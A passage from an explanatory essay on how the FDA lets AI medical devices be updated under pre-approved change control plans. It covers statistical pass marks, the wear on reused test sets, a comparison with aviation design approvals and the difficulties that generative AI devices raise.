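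| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube software for X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example shows how strict the system is meant to be. A manufacturer that could change the reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer in each case, could choose an easier test. The patient monitor example shows a drawback of this strictness. The manufacturer finds by chance that its retrained model can give earlier warnings, but it cannot advertise this ability until the FDA has reviewed it.

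### A lung device updated under its plan

Fibresolve is an AI device that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised the original device and its update plan together, under the number DEN220040. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developers later used the plan to update the model.

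The new version had to meet the same requirements as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. These conditions should stop a clearly worse update from reaching patients, but they would also allow one that was no better.

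### An update that passes and one that fails

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on new scans. The company tests each new version on 1,000 scans from patients who had a stroke. It may release the version only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 90%.

The company calculates the interval with Wilson's formula, where p is the share of strokes detected, n is the number of scans and z is 1.96:

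(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Strokes detected out of 1,000 | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 930 | 91.2% to 94.4% | Release |
| 919 | 90.04% to 93.4% | Release, by the smallest possible margin |
| 915 | 89.6% to 93.1% | Record the failure and do not release |

The version that detected 915 strokes scored above 90% but failed because its true sensitivity could plausibly be below 90%. Under the FDA's guidance, the company can repeat the test only if it finds that the failure was caused by something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. The rule also rejects some good models. A version with a true sensitivity of 91.5% would fail about two times in three.

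The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because software that flagged every scan would detect all 1,000 strokes. It should set requirements for important groups of patients as well, but small groups give weak evidence. If 100 of the scans came from patients under 50 and the software detected 85 of those strokes, the interval for that group would run from about 77% to 91%. The company could not tell whether the software worked worse for younger patients or the result was due to chance.

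### Why one test set wears out

Collecting 1,000 new stroke scans for every update is expensive. If one scan in 20 showed a stroke, the company would have to collect about 20,000 scans to find them. The company might therefore want to keep using the original set, but each reuse makes a pass less convincing.

Part of the problem is that a version can pass by luck. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% should fail, but has about a 2% chance of passing. If the company tried 20 such versions and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be more than a third.

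The company also learns from each result. The version that detected 915 strokes needed only four more to pass. If engineers studied the 85 scans it missed and added similar ones to the training data, the next version might detect four of them while performing hardly any better on new patients. Even if the engineers never saw the scans, repeatedly choosing the version with the best score would gradually fit the product to the test set. The set would also become less representative as hospitals changed their equipment.

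The FDA wants manufacturers to keep test data away from the people developing the model. It asks manufacturers that intend to reuse test data how they will prevent the resulting bias, but it doesn't limit the number of uses. A plan could require testing every update on some new scans, or have an outside body hold the test set and report only whether a version passed.

The company could also raise the pass mark. If the plan allowed ten tests on the same set, a standard correction would replace the 95% interval with a 99.5% interval, and a version would have to detect 927 strokes instead of 919. A version with a true sensitivity of 93% would then pass about two times in three, down from more than nine times in ten under the original rule. The correction works only if the company learns very little from each test beyond the result.

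A good overall score can also hide a change in which patients the software misses. Choi and colleagues point out that an updated model can get cases wrong that its predecessor got right, which can lower the performance of people who rely on it. Two versions might each miss 70 strokes, but different ones, and a doctor who had learned the old version's weaknesses would be checking for the wrong errors. Reporting the newly missed cases separately would help show this change.

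### Few plans so far, and limited public evidence

Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had plans for pre-approved updates, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. US manufacturers made 17 of them. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so later figures may be higher.

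The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and how users will learn about updates, but it lets manufacturers leave out trade secrets. The study of 2024 devices found that only 43.5% of summaries gave patients' sex and only 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. An outsider therefore often cannot tell from the summary who was in the original test, even if the manufacturer promises that an update will work equally well for all groups.

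A more serious objection is that nobody at the FDA checks the results before an update reaches patients. The manufacturer decides whether a change fits the plan, runs the test and judges whether the new version passed. The FDA can reply that it has already reviewed the test and its pass mark, so the manufacturer has less room for judgement than if it devised the test afterwards. The manufacturer must also keep the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. However, these safeguards depend on honest records, and a company under pressure to release an update could omit failed attempts.

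Plans may also be too narrow to be useful. When the FDA proposed similar guidance for devices in general, its officials were still working out which changes they could allow, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. That uncertainty may explain some of the low take-up and should fall as the FDA authorises more plans. Other regulators are following. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for authorities that want to allow such plans, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports. The EU's exemption for planned changes does not specify how detailed a plan must be, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the FDA's system as the most developed model to draw on.

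### Trusting the plan or the organisation

Under European aviation rules, an approved design organisation can, within the terms of its approval, classify changes to an aircraft as minor or major and approve the minor ones without sending each to EASA. It can also obtain permission to approve certain major changes. EASA grants these powers after assessing the organisation's staff and procedures, which must include an independent check of each demonstration of compliance.

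| | FDA change control plan | Design organisation's approval powers |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority assesses in advance | The changes, the tests and the pass marks | The organisation's competence and procedures |
| Changes covered | Significant changes that the manufacturer foresaw | Minor changes, foreseen or not, and sometimes certain major ones |
| Who decides whether a change qualifies | The manufacturer | The design organisation |
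| Main weakness | The tests may miss a new kind of fault | The organisation may misjudge a change |

Device manufacturers can also make insignificant changes themselves and document them in their quality systems. This is closer to how aviation handles minor changes than the plans the FDA pre-approves, which cover changes that would otherwise need a new application. The manufacturer's competence still matters, especially for the riskiest devices, because the FDA must reject a plan for one of these if the manufacturer's production controls do not meet its quality rules. Under the 510(k) route, the FDA can withhold clearance on those grounds only if the failure to comply is likely to create a serious risk to health.

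A plan written at the start would probably not have included Boeing's late extension of MCAS to low speeds, whereas an organisation with the power to approve minor changes could have classified the extension as minor. Under the plan, Boeing would then have had to apply for approval again, but only if it had admitted that the extension was outside the plan.

Another advantage of the FDA's approach for retraining is that a company with a plan makes the change first and then measures the result, whereas a design organisation has to classify a change before testing it.

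### Can a general-purpose model have a plan?

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should handle devices built on generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper and stresses that it is not even draft guidance. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026.

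Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that these devices are hard to fit into a plan because they accept open-ended questions, perform several tasks and can answer similar questions differently. The stroke software has one task and errors that can be counted. A chatbot that advises patients could give safe advice about headaches and dangerous advice about insulin, so a plan would need a test for each.

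The manufacturer may not control the update. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device can change when the developer of its underlying model updates the model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA insists that the manufacturer evaluate the finished device and asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to these updates. Using a fixed, dated version of the model would solve only part of the problem.

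One proposal would let model developers give the FDA a file on their model, which the agency could consult when reviewing devices. This could protect trade secrets while giving the FDA more information than a system card contains. Accepting the file would not mean authorising the model, and each device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

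Another idea is closer to aviation's reliance on competence, except that the FDA would assess the device's competence instead of the company's. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an assessment modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. One weakness of the comparison with doctors is that an update may change the model after it passes, so the manufacturer would have to repeat at least part of the assessment each time.

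The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if manufacturers monitored their devices closely afterwards. That might be reasonable for software that drafts letters for a doctor to check. It would be much harder to justify for software that gives advice patients follow on their own, because monitoring would find some faults only after they had hurt someone.

For a general-purpose model outside medicine, a developer could probably write a narrow plan for some changes to the serving stack, such as moving the same weights to a new chip if the answers stayed within a stated tolerance on a fixed set of questions. Changes to the system prompt would be harder to plan, since Anthropic's 2026 instruction to keep answers short seemed harmless through weeks of testing. Retraining would be harder still, because "make the model more helpful" is not a specific change, and without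 a defined intended use, the developer would not know which tests could show that the model was still suitable.

If a regulator approved the developer as an organisation, it would not need a list of every change, and AI developers already employ people who could run the necessary checks. But EASA can judge a design organisation partly by how well its engineers show compliance with detailed rules for aircraft, whereas an authority approving an AI developer today would have no such rules to apply.
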